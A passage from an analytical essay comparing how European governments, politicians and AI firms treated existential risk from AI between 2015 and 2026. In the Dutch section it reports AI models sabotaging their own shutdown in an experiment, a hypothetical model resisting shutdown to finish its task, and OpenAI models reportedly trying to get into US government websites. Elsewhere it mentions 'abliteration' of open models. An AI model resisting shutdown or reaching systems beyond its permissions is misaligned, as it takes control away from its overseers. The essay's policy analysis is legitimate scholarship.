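Loi and colleagues' other main target is longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. If AI had a 1% chance of preventing a trillion future lives, to use invented numbers, the expected loss would be ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and almost no present injustice could matter as much. Loi and colleagues reply that such a probability is somebody's judgment about an unprecedented event, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that dignity and rights are not quantities that a large enough number can outweigh. They add that such calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations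 could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats, and they consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

Like Mensch, Loi and colleagues suspect that talk of extinction suits the big AI companies. They reason that such talk threatens no near-term profits, because either AI stays controllable and business continues, or humanity dies out and profits no longer matter. Mensch used his version of this suspicion to oppose regulation that would burden Mistral, whereas AlgorithmWatch wants companies held accountable for what their systems do now.

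The criticism of longtermism is more convincing than the conclusion that attention should go elsewhere. A person who ignores future generations can still worry about extinction, because a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths. The 1% figure is uncertain too, but that does not mean the risk is zero.

Loi and colleagues don't claim that the existential risk is zero. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, accept that future people matter, and are open to forecasting and other quantitative methods. They come close to dismissing the risk in one line near the end, where they write that humanity's survival of "an abstract future intelligence" is not what is at stake. In the rest of the paper, they rank the risk below others and give reasons. AlgorithmWatch has some interest in the argument because it competes for attention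 and philanthropic money with the movements it says receive "outsized resources", but this interest differs from Mistral's.

Some German experts sound more like the French sceptics. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a government-funded network of AI specialists, described companies' definitions of AGI as mostly driven by marketing, and put the phrase "fiction instead of facts" next to the public's fears of losing control. In comments on the International AI Safety Report, published by idw, Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, said he thought faulty systems were the greatest danger. People interviewed by Field and colleagues also reported scepticism in Germany. Evidently, experts can be suspicious of American marketing even without a national champion to defend.

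Germany also had early advocates for taking AI existential risk seriously. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German-language paper for an effective-altruist foundation, argued that people should take very large risks seriously even if they are improbable. One co-author, Thomas Metzinger, a well-known philosopher at the University of Mainz, later joined the European Commission's expert group on AI and proposed a "red line" against AI that people can no longer understand or control. In 2019 he complained publicly that industry members had pressed the group to drop the phrase. One of the lead writers of the International AI Safety Report came from the KIRA Center, a newer Berlin think tank. According to *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, an opinion piece in Berliner Zeitung, more than 150 German professors had supported a PauseAI appeal for red lines and binding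 safety standards by October 2026. A professor could sign such an appeal without expecting extinction, however.

This fits the network explanation fairly well. Germany had at least twice as many effective altruists per person as France, its advocates started earlier, and its ministers did not ridicule them. Wildberger's remark that the risks had gone unheard also fits. But these advocates did not prevent the 2023 joint paper, and the 2026 institute had more to do with cybersecurity than with their work. Germany may also have shown restraint simply because, unlike France, it was not hosting a summit that it wanted to be about investment.

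### Italy

Italy signed the joint paper although it had no company like Mistral or Aleph Alpha. It had AI start-ups, such as iGenius in Milan, but in 2023 none could plausibly claim to be catching up with OpenAI.

Italy's government was concerned about AI. In September 2023 the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told the United Nations that AI could not be a zone without rules and called for global governance. Six weeks later she was the only G7 leader other than the British host to attend the Bletchley summit in person. Italy's independent data-protection authority had already blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. In September 2025 the Italian parliament passed the EU's first comprehensive national AI law, which made harmful deepfakes a crime.

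Italy gave industrial reasons for its position in 2023. At the Rome meeting, its enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, and his French and German colleagues asked for innovation-friendly rules with less bureaucracy. The joint paper gave similar reasons, and Italy was among the critics of the December compromise, according to Akin Gump. A government can want such rules for its manufacturers or for start-ups it hopes to have one day, so Italy could have had an industrial motive even without a champion.

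It's easier to see why France and Germany wanted Italy. National governments can block a law in the Council if at least four of them, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, refuse to support it. In 2023, Germany's 84 million people and France's 68 million made up 34% of the EU's population of about 449 million. Adding Italy's 59 million raised the share to 47%, so the three needed only one more country, however small. Italy may have asked for something in return, on this law or another, but only the governments' internal papers could show whether it did.

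The prominent Italian sceptic Luciano Floridi complicates the explanations that rely on researchers' surroundings. In 2016 the philosopher argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and mocked the people who expected them. He was then a professor at Oxford, where effective altruism began, so distance from the movement cannot explain his contempt, and neither can French schooling.

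The network explanation is weakest in Italy, which had even fewer effective altruists than France in 2018. Yet Meloni talked about AI as a danger to be governed, and no Italian official is known for the kind of ridicule heard in Paris, so a shortage of advocates isn't enough to produce open dismissal. The company version is also weaker here, at least as an account of who opposed the rule. The cultural explanation correctly predicts less dismissal than in France, but so does any explanation based on something peculiar to France.

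### Spain

Spain held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023, so its officials negotiated with the Parliament on behalf of all member states. They proposed heavier obligations for the most capable models, which France, Germany and Italy rejected. Spain then had to reconvene the governments on 23 November to try to resolve the disagreement (Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*).

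This doesn't show that Spain itself wanted strict rules. A presidency is supposed to find a compromise, and Spain could take credit for one only if it was reached by the end of December. Graduated duties were an obvious compromise for any chair to propose between the Parliament and three governments close to a blocking minority.

Spain's actions outside that role are more informative. In August 2023, months before the deadlock, it created an agency to supervise AI, although EU law did not yet require one. In September 2026, when it had no negotiation to chair, its digital minister, Óscar López, called for an international agreement on AI risks (Süddeutsche Zeitung). Spain therefore seems to have favoured regulation even when nobody needed it to broker a deal. However, the agency was meant for ordinary harms such as discrimination, and López spoke after the incidents of the summer of 2026,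 so neither step shows that Spanish officials worried about extinction in 2023.

Spanish researchers took different public positions. Ramón López de Mántaras, one of the founders of AI research in the country, has argued for years that AI lacks common sense, much as LeCun does, but he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia, who studies how to measure machine intelligence, has organised international workshops on AI safety. Neither Spain nor Italy had a domestic sceptic with LeCun's standing and access to government. The incentive explanation predicts the quieter tone in both countries if reputation is the mechanism, though nobody has measured what their researchers think in private.

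Spain fits the company version of the industrial explanation, because the country had no national champion and resisted neither the rule nor the warnings. But Italy had no national champion either, and it opposed the rule. Both countries had few effective altruists, so the network explanation cannot explain why they differed. Domestic politics might explain it, since a left-wing coalition governed Spain and a right-wing one governed Italy, but Germany's government included the Greens and also opposed the rule.

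Spain also wanted some independence in AI. Its government paid for ALIA, a family of public language models trained at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with an emphasis on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. But it didn't claim that the dangers of AI were invented to keep Spain out of the market. ALIA was a far smaller project than Mistral's, and no safety rule under discussion threatened it, so the Spanish government had less to gain from such a claim than the French government did.

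## The United Kingdom and the Netherlands

In March 2023 a British government white paper on AI briefly described existential risk as high in impact but low in probability. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. Still, no other large European government had moved so far toward taking the risk seriously. Britain also had many more effective altruists and specialist institutes than France, so if the network explanation holds anywhere, it should hold there.

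### Britain's turn in 2023

The British network was old by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Jaan Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford institute £13.3 million in 2018. Researchers at Oxford also set up GovAI, a centre that trains people for AI policy work, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was seconded to the Cabinet Office. In September 2021 the government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

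The sentence in the strategy had not yet become policy, and in the spring of 2023 British ministers were still thinking largely about industry. That April they announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) puts its funding at £100 million. Ministers wanted the taskforce to build sovereign British capabilities as well as to make AI safe, and a French minister could have stated the same aims.

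On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out six days later. In early June Sunak announced a global summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic". On 12 June he said that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Within a week he had chosen the taskforce's head, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in April against a race to "God-like AI".

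The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In October Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. He launched it on the second day of the Bletchley summit, seven months after the white paper.

Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was also pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration is therefore partly a result of British diplomacy, which makes France's signature weaker evidence of what French officials would have written by themselves.

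### Money, people and influence

The best-documented link between effective-altruist money and the British government is Paul Christiano, who joined the taskforce's advisory board. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano's employer, in 2017. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which the British government had taken on as a technical partner. The department responsible did not answer when the newspaper asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

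Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce in autumn 2023 and became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. Hogarth hired researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, including David Krueger.

These links show who knew, employed and paid whom, but not that any of these people changed an official's mind. The dates also make it unlikely that those who joined the taskforce caused the government's change of position. Christiano's appointment became public in September, more than three months after the Downing Street meeting. Sunak was already worried, or at least committed to appearing worried, when his government recruited these advisers.

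The older network has a different problem as an explanation, because it had been making its case for 18 years and ministers still wrote the relaxed white paper. Circumstances changed over the next ten weeks. GPT-4 had just come out, famous scientists were signing open letters, and the heads of three companies came to see the prime minister. A defender of the network explanation can fairly reply that the letters also reached Paris without a comparable effect on the government, but London differed from Paris in several other ways.

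The network probably made Britain's response faster and more technical, though the evidence that it caused the worry about AI risk is weaker. When Sunak wanted people who could test models for dangerous capabilities, he could find dozens within an hour or two of London, some of whom already knew how government worked. Macron could not have staffed a similar taskforce in three months from the few French specialists, even if he had wanted one.

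The United Kingdom had conflicts of interest too. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, which stood to gain if governments trusted cautious companies. Anyone who thinks Mensch's seat on a French committee taints its conclusions should also be uneasy about Hogarth's appointment, although Hogarth promised to sell stakes that conflicted with the job.

### Why a British prime minister might worry anyway

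Google DeepMind is the most obvious alternative cause. Demis Hassabis, who runs it from London, had signed the statement on extinction and was one of the three visitors in May. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's dossier, notes that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of that company, took leave from it to prepare the summit for Sunak. This network consisted of start-up investors and had little to do with effective altruism.

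DeepMind also matters because it gave British ministers a local AI star to defer to, as French ministers had in LeCun. Britain's most successful AI scientist gave ministers who asked a warning, while LeCun told French ministers that the warning was ridiculous.

Britain had diplomatic reasons too. Since Brexit it had no vote on the AI Act, and it could not match American or Chinese spending on models. But it could invite both countries to a summit on AI safety, and both came. Sunak told a London audience in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He announced the summit while visiting Washington. Britain already shares intelligence with the United States, so it has less to fear from American controls on AI than the French AI Commission thought France had.

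The security services were also interested. Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board held national-security posts, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Such officials could want dangerous models tested because one might help somebody build a biological weapon, even if they did not believe AI could cause human extinction.

Each of these causes could have produced a summit without effective altruists. The two governments also faced different consequences for admitting that AI might be catastrophic. Sunak said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the companies that came to Bletchley accepted no binding duties. In the same weeks, French officials were negotiating a law with fines. The admission committed the British government to a conference and a research institute, while in Brussels it would have strengthened the case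 for duties that France was trying to remove. Some of the contrast between the two governments may therefore reflect these consequences more than a difference in belief.

### What Britain does to the industrial explanation

Britain is a counterexample to the idea that a country with an important AI laboratory will play down the danger. It is consistent with the more careful version of that idea, in which leading companies benefit from public alarm about AI and trailing companies benefit from its absence, because DeepMind was a leader. DeepMind also belonged to Google, so although British ministers were proud of it, they had no national champion whose survival depended on light rules.

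Stability AI, based in London, resembled Mistral in 2023. It trailed the leaders in language models and released many of its models openly, so the careful version of the industrial explanation predicts that its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, would have mocked the warnings. Instead, he signed the open letter asking for a pause. This is only one case, and Stability AI was better known for generating images than for chatbots, but Mostaque had much the same commercial interests as Mensch and took the opposite position in public.

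This comparison gives more support to the independence version of the explanation, in which governments dismiss the risk because they fear American control. Sunak's government accepted dependence on American models and asked for early access to them, so under this version Britain should have dismissed the risk less than France, as it did.

British interest in the subject continued after Sunak left office. According to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers have urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a law against developing superintelligence. That is about one in twenty members of the two houses.

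### The Dutch parliament

The Netherlands is a closer match for France. It is bound by the same AI Act, and it has no company that builds frontier models. It also has two organisations devoted to AI existential risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, founded in 2021, tries to raise public awareness. PauseAI, the parent of the French group Pause IA, began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma paused his work as head of a software firm. He had become worried after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

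Dutch politicians had already raised related questions. In a motion of 28 March 2023 (*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*), the liberal member of parliament Dekker-Abdulaziz used the English term "AI alignment" and called for new research on it. She cited the WRR, a council of scholars that advises the government. The lower house accepted the motion unanimously, according to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's programme for a debate in Amsterdam where she later appeared with Meindertsma. When she proposed the motion, the Observatory existed but PauseAI did not.

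Her motion was about keeping AI in line with society's norms and values, which is much broader than preventing loss of control. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of families as benefit fraudsters, partly through its use of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the scandal brought down a government in 2021. A member could have voted for alignment research because of that scandal, without considering extinction.

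A later and more specific motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), warned that people might lose control of advanced autonomous systems. Its four sponsors, from parties of the left, centre and right, proposed it in May 2024, two months after the French AI Commission had called such prospects hypothetical. They asked for an international strategy to oppose disruptive autonomous systems around the world. The cabinet eventually sent parliament a much milder strategy, which aimed to strengthen Dutch prosperity and competitiveness, reduce dependence, and keep AI safe and in line with human rights.

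### The Dutch security services

In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services and the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism published a joint assessment of AI. Senator Peter Nicolaï summarised it in written questions to the government (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026). By his account, the services concluded that autonomous AI able to take control over people was "for now" no threat to national security and was very unlikely to become one. They expected trouble mainly from people who deliberately misused AI.

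This is close to what the French Commission had concluded nine months earlier. The services' view might even count as dismissal under the definition used here, since they judged the danger too remote to shape their work for the moment. But they stated a probability, left room to revise it, and did not accuse anyone of science fiction or marketing. Officials in two countries could therefore make much the same estimate and express it very differently, so an explanation of French dismissal has to cover how officials expressed their estimate as well as the estimate itself.

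By October 2026 Simone Smit, the head of the civilian service, had changed her position. She said in a podcast that AI was perhaps even a threat in its own right, apart from what hostile people do with it (Metro's *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026)). A month earlier, Nicolaï had asked whether that summer's incidents had changed the services' assessment. He also found a gap in a draft law that defines the civilian service's task as investigating people and organisations. He asked whom the service would investigate if an AI system attacked Dutch infrastructure without anyone intending it to.

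### Whether Dutch activism changed policy

Laurens Dassen, who leads the small pan-European party Volt, is the member of parliament closest to the activists' position. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, his policy paper from June 2026, proposes a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a ban on AI that poses too great a danger to human dignity. To explain loss of control, Dassen gives the example of a model whose only task is to count potatoes in a factory. The model can work out that it has to keep running to finish, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. In response to people who, like Mensch, trust in an off switch, Dassen cites an experiment in which eight of thirteen language models sabotaged their own shutdown. The experiment was artificial, and a person could still have cut the power, but it shows that a shutdown instruction is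 not always enough.

Dassen counted how often his colleagues had raised AI, and the result suggests that activism had not worked. Members had recently proposed about 25 motions on AI a year, just over half a per cent of all motions. Of the 69 that he classified, 40 were mostly about AI's opportunities and 29 expressed some concern, but only eight asked for regulation. Members had proposed 916 motions on asylum in the same period. The governing parties' coalition agreement mentioned AI twice.

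His proposals met with little enthusiasm. In July the cabinet saw no need for a special European summit on AI, Dassen (2026) complained in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*. When he tried to interest other party leaders in new rules at the main budget debate in September, they mostly joked about Prime Minister Rob Jetten's use of AI to write social media posts. But the Christian Democrat leader, Henri Bontenbal, backed a Dutch AI safety institute, perhaps shared with Germany and France (Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*). When news broke a week later that OpenAI's models had tried to get into American government websites, Dassen asked for a "breathing space" for such models (EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf*).

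The state secretary for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, had to answer questions on the subject twice that year. In June a parliamentary committee asked her what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and what limits it would set. In her reply, *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en de impact op toekomstige generaties* (Aerdts, 2026), she began by saying that AI was gradually improving at more and more tasks. The French Commission had also seen progress as gradual, and had found this reassuring. In September Chris Stoffer, of a small conservative Protestant party, asked about warnings from AI researchers that the technology might wipe out humanity. Aerdts replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (Aerdts, 2026). The same day, Cedar News reported in *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) that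 the cabinet opposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

On 6 November the Dutch cabinet adopted a general vision for AI and said it was looking into a national safety institute, which could help to recognise new risks in time (Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026)). Activists had wanted more attention to such risks for years, but the cabinet acted after a summer of incidents and several months after Germany had decided to set up an institute. The threats the cabinet named were cyberattacks, disinformation and dependence on a few foreign companies.

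The activists may have had more influence on ideas than on decisions. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory was already promoting an international treaty on AI safety before Dassen's paper, for example in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). Dassen could have got the idea of a treaty from Barten, or just as easily from the history of nuclear weapons, which he uses as a comparison.

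The Dutch record supports only part of the network explanation. The Netherlands had more advocates per capita than France, and its officials did not ridicule the danger. But neither did officials in Germany or Italy, and Italy had hardly any advocates. Before 2026, Dutch policy also addressed existential risk no more than German policy did. PauseAI was a volunteer movement that held its first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, whereas British specialists held salaried jobs and went on secondment to ministries. If networks matter, the Dutch experience suggests that paid specialists with access to government matter more than volunteer campaigners.

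### ASML's stake in Mistral

In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%, and ASML's finance director joined one of Mistral's committees. The Netherlands thus gained an indirect interest in an AI developer that trailed its competitors, yet Dutch officials became more worried about AI's dangers.

This is a weaker test than it looks, because ASML's stake in Mistral was small, equal to less than 5% of ASML's 2024 sales. ASML earns its money by selling machines to the chipmakers that supply almost everyone in AI, so it profits when the whole industry grows, and a worldwide pause would hurt it far more than any rule that burdened Mistral. Dassen proposes to involve ASML differently, by having the government and investors talk to such companies about building checks into AI chips, so that inspectors could verify under a treaty how people use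 the chips.

The Dutch also came under American pressure early, and from 2019 their government kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Officials did not respond by calling AI risk an American invention. In June 2026, the same month he proposed his non-proliferation treaty, Dassen and a colleague asked the government to help create European frontier models, so that access to AI would not depend on the "unilateral decisions" of other countries (Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*). Like Wildberger in Germany, Dassen fears both American control and the technology itself. The cabinet's aim is more modest than the French one. It wants enough knowledge and capacity to keep its access to important technology and make its own choices, but it says outright that it does not seek full independence.

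### The retreat from "safety" in 2025

In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that, as Kraus pointed out, did not contain the word "safety". They worried about electricity grids and about people missing out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. The 2025 statement left out the word even though Canada, Bengio's home country, hosted the meeting. However, the G7 needs American agreement, and the new Trump administration regarded much of AI safety as a cover for regulation or left-wing politics.

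Days after the Paris summit of February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had also refused to sign the summit's declaration, citing national security and a lack of clarity about global governance. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested in a RUSI commentary that the refusal could be a defence of what the Bletchley summit had begun, though Campos runs an AI safety organisation and had reason to hope so. The United States also refused to sign, so Britain may simply have been staying close to Washington.

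Matt Clifford, who had prepared Sunak's 2023 safety summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the new Labour government, which published it in January 2025. Britain's specialists were at least as numerous as before, but they did not stop their government from talking mainly about growth. They did keep their institute, which continued to study loss of control and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. This suggests that a network can protect an institution once the government has created it, even when ministers lose interest in the network's message.

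The number of effective altruists in a country determines little about its position on AI regulation. Sweden had several times as many per person as France in 2018, yet its prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act in the first half of 2025. The Dutch lower house rejected a similar request that September, although five right-wing parties voted for it (Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025)). Party politics explains those votes better than advocacy about existential risk does.

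France was early in dropping safety as the main subject of AI diplomacy. Its officials were planning a summit about adoption well before Donald Trump's election in November 2024, so they were not following him. Kraus also found that G7 governments talked mostly about AI's benefits from 2016 to 2018 and became cautious in 2023. That makes the cautious years look like the exception, so Britain's behaviour in 2023 needs explaining at least as much as France's does.

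France stood out among European governments for ridiculing the idea of existential risk from AI. The British changed a name and the G7 left out a word, but neither put up banners about science fiction. The closest parallel was US Vice President JD Vance, who mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech at the Paris summit.

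## France before Mistral and after the incidents of 2026

In February 2025 Anne Bouverot, Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, said there was no evidence that an AI system could escape human control. French philosophy changed little over the next 21 months, but on 9 November 2026 Macron himself wrote that AI brought "real risks to our collective security" and that people had already seen this happen. NDTV (2026) reproduces his post in full.

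The argument from speed is that a cause that stays the same can't by itself explain a change. A quick change in the French position is therefore evidence for causes that can change quickly, such as commercial interests and events, over those that change slowly, such as intellectual traditions.

However, a quick change of mind refutes only the strong claim that French traditions stop evidence from counting, not the milder claim that they lower officials' initial estimate of the risk. Suppose a French official puts the chance that AI agents will one day escape all control at 1 in 1,000, because of what he read at school, and a British official puts it at 1 in 100. Both then hear of an incident that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Each should multiply the odds by ten, which takes the French official to about 1% and the British official to about 9%. Both have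 changed their minds quickly, but the French official is still much less worried. The milder claim therefore remains plausible if French officials are still less worried than others who saw the same incidents.

### 2015 to April 2023

The idea that machines might overtake humans was familiar in France well before ChatGPT. In 2017, Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon turned entrepreneur, had a popular success with *La Guerre des intelligences*, about the competition between brains and machines, and Ganascia published his attack on the singularity.

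Parliament had considered the idea too. In March 2017 the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot completed *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"), a report for OPECST, the parliamentary science office. They said AI needed demystifying because mistaken visions of catastrophe caused much of the public's reluctance about it. Their first proposal was to avoid overly strict legal constraints on AI research. So French legislators were combining dismissal of catastrophic risk with a dislike of heavy rules six years before Mistral was founded.

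The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani wrote the more influential report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). He and his team mentioned existential threats only in passing, as speculation, and focused on algorithms that already affected people's lives. They worried about biased and opaque decisions, and proposed a body of public experts to audit algorithms. Macron launched his €1.5 billion AI plan the day after the report came out. In an interview with *Wired* that week, he dwelt on the dangers to jobs, privacy and democracy, and said he was "dead against" letting machines decide to kill. The data-protection regulator, CNIL, had raised the question of how humans could keep the upper hand in the title of a December 2017 report, but the report was about algorithms that sort students and job applicants.

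Existential risk was therefore mostly absent from government statements before 2023, while parliamentarians and scientists who considered it tended to dismiss it. The network explanation fits the government's silence, since hardly anybody in France was pressing ministers on the subject. The cultural explanation is a better fit for the dismissal, but dismissal was not unique to France. In October 2016 a White House committee under Barack Obama concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, which counts as dismissal under the definition used here. French officials held roughly the same view as American officials in 2017. The difference appeared in 2023, when the British and American governments began to act and the French government mostly did not, apart from signing the Bletchley Declaration.

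Yann LeCun was milder about AI risk in those years. In January 2015 he joined Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis in signing a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". In October 2017 he told *The Verge* that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence, so many questions about them were premature, though people could still think about them. By 2023 he was calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous".

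LeCun's estimate of AI's abilities had barely changed, and in 2024 he was still comparing AI systems unfavourably with cats. But people now wanted governments to act on the danger. The hardening of his position fits the incentive explanation, since limits on AI development would have hurt his employer, Meta. It would also be a natural reaction from anyone who thought a silly idea was about to become law.

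The most useful evidence from before Mistral concerns the AI Act. France held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022. The previous presidency, Slovenia's, had proposed leaving general-purpose AI systems largely outside the law. In May 2022, in Cédric O's last days as digital minister, the French presidency circulated a text that would have required providers of these systems to meet several of the duties for high-risk AI if customers might use the systems for high-risk purposes. Eighteen months later, after Mistral was founded and while O was advising it, the French government rejected binding rules for foundation models.

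The company version of the industrial explanation predicted this reversal, which is probably the best evidence for that version. The evidence has two weaknesses. A presidency looks for compromises, so the text may not have reflected what the French government itself wanted. ChatGPT also came out between the two dates and made general-purpose models look far more valuable, which could have turned a government against the duties even if Mistral had never existed. Either way, the reversal concerned a rule. Macron's government was quiet about extinction both in 2022 and when it opposed the duties.

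France's preference for institutions of its own design is also older than Mistral. In 2018 Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. It became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with expert centres in Paris and Montreal and working groups on responsible AI, data, the future of work and innovation. The independence version predicted such an initiative. It also predicted hostility from 2018 onwards to worries about existential risk, but the record shows little from the government, as distinct from parliament, besides a lack of interest.

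### INESIA

The French government began building the capacity to test advanced AI while the organisers of its Paris summit were still joking about science fiction. It announced a plan for a testing centre in May 2024, and on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened, it announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, known as INESIA.

INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help French regulators. It is supervised by the SGDSN, the defence and national security secretariat that answers to the prime minister, and by the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, whose job is to help French business. They asked INESIA to study AI's systemic risks to national security, support the authorities that apply AI rules, and assess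 how reliably models perform.

INESIA can't order a company to do anything, but the British institute has no regulatory powers either, and only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. A clearer difference is that the British taskforce started with £100 million, whereas the French government created no new legal entity for INESIA and announced no separate budget. The researchers still belong to the four member bodies, so an outsider can't easily tell how many of them study loss of control, or whether anyone does so full time.

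INESIA complicates the argument from speed, because part of the French change was gradual and came before the incidents of 2026. In 2018 Villani wanted public auditors, for reasons unrelated to extinction. In 2024 the AI Commission wanted a capacity to evaluate advanced models, although it considered the worst dangers hypothetical. A state that can't test models itself has to trust the companies that make them, or the institutes in London and Washington. A government that cares about independence would dislike that, whatever it believed about extinction.

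### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

The Paris Call came out of an online meeting of about 50 participants that Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian page notes that the statement was open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not the omission.

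The wording was apparently still changing too. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the subjects that urgently need results, but the Canadian version doesn't.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the meeting. Germany, Italy and Spain are also missing from both lists. German and Spanish ministers had called for international rules that September, so whether a government signed is a poor measure of its concern.

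The phrase "loss of control" occurs once, in the first of three commitments. There, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework is meant to focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear, as in the Bletchley Declaration.

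The signatories also promise to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they do, outside researchers could compare how an American and a French model behaved in the same test, which is often impossible now because each developer chooses its own tests.

The promise of independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will "support" evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets one outside team look at its models could reasonably say that it complies. All the signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but many of those standards still have to be written.

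Developers also promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping any model operations they control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages is a real addition, because a system can cause trouble before a company sells it. But the limit to operations they control matters a great deal to Mistral, because it exempts the copies of its published models that other people run. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a published model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they commit to nothing specific about it and want to preserve the benefits of open weights.

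Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. The signatories want to share information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, but they agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The Élysée's announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, complained that the Call had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which Mistral signed in Seoul, were stricter in this respect. Each signatory agreed to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to hold back a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

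In October Arthur Mensch dismissed warnings about loss of control because operators can disconnect software. His signature a month later is less of a reversal than it looks, since he concedes nothing by promising an off switch if he believes he can always disconnect his product. He does accept evaluation for loss of control, but Mistral had already accepted that in July 2025 when it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice. The company has signed such texts since 2024 while its leaders dismissed the risk, so one more signature is weak evidence of what they believe.

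### Whether French officials changed their minds

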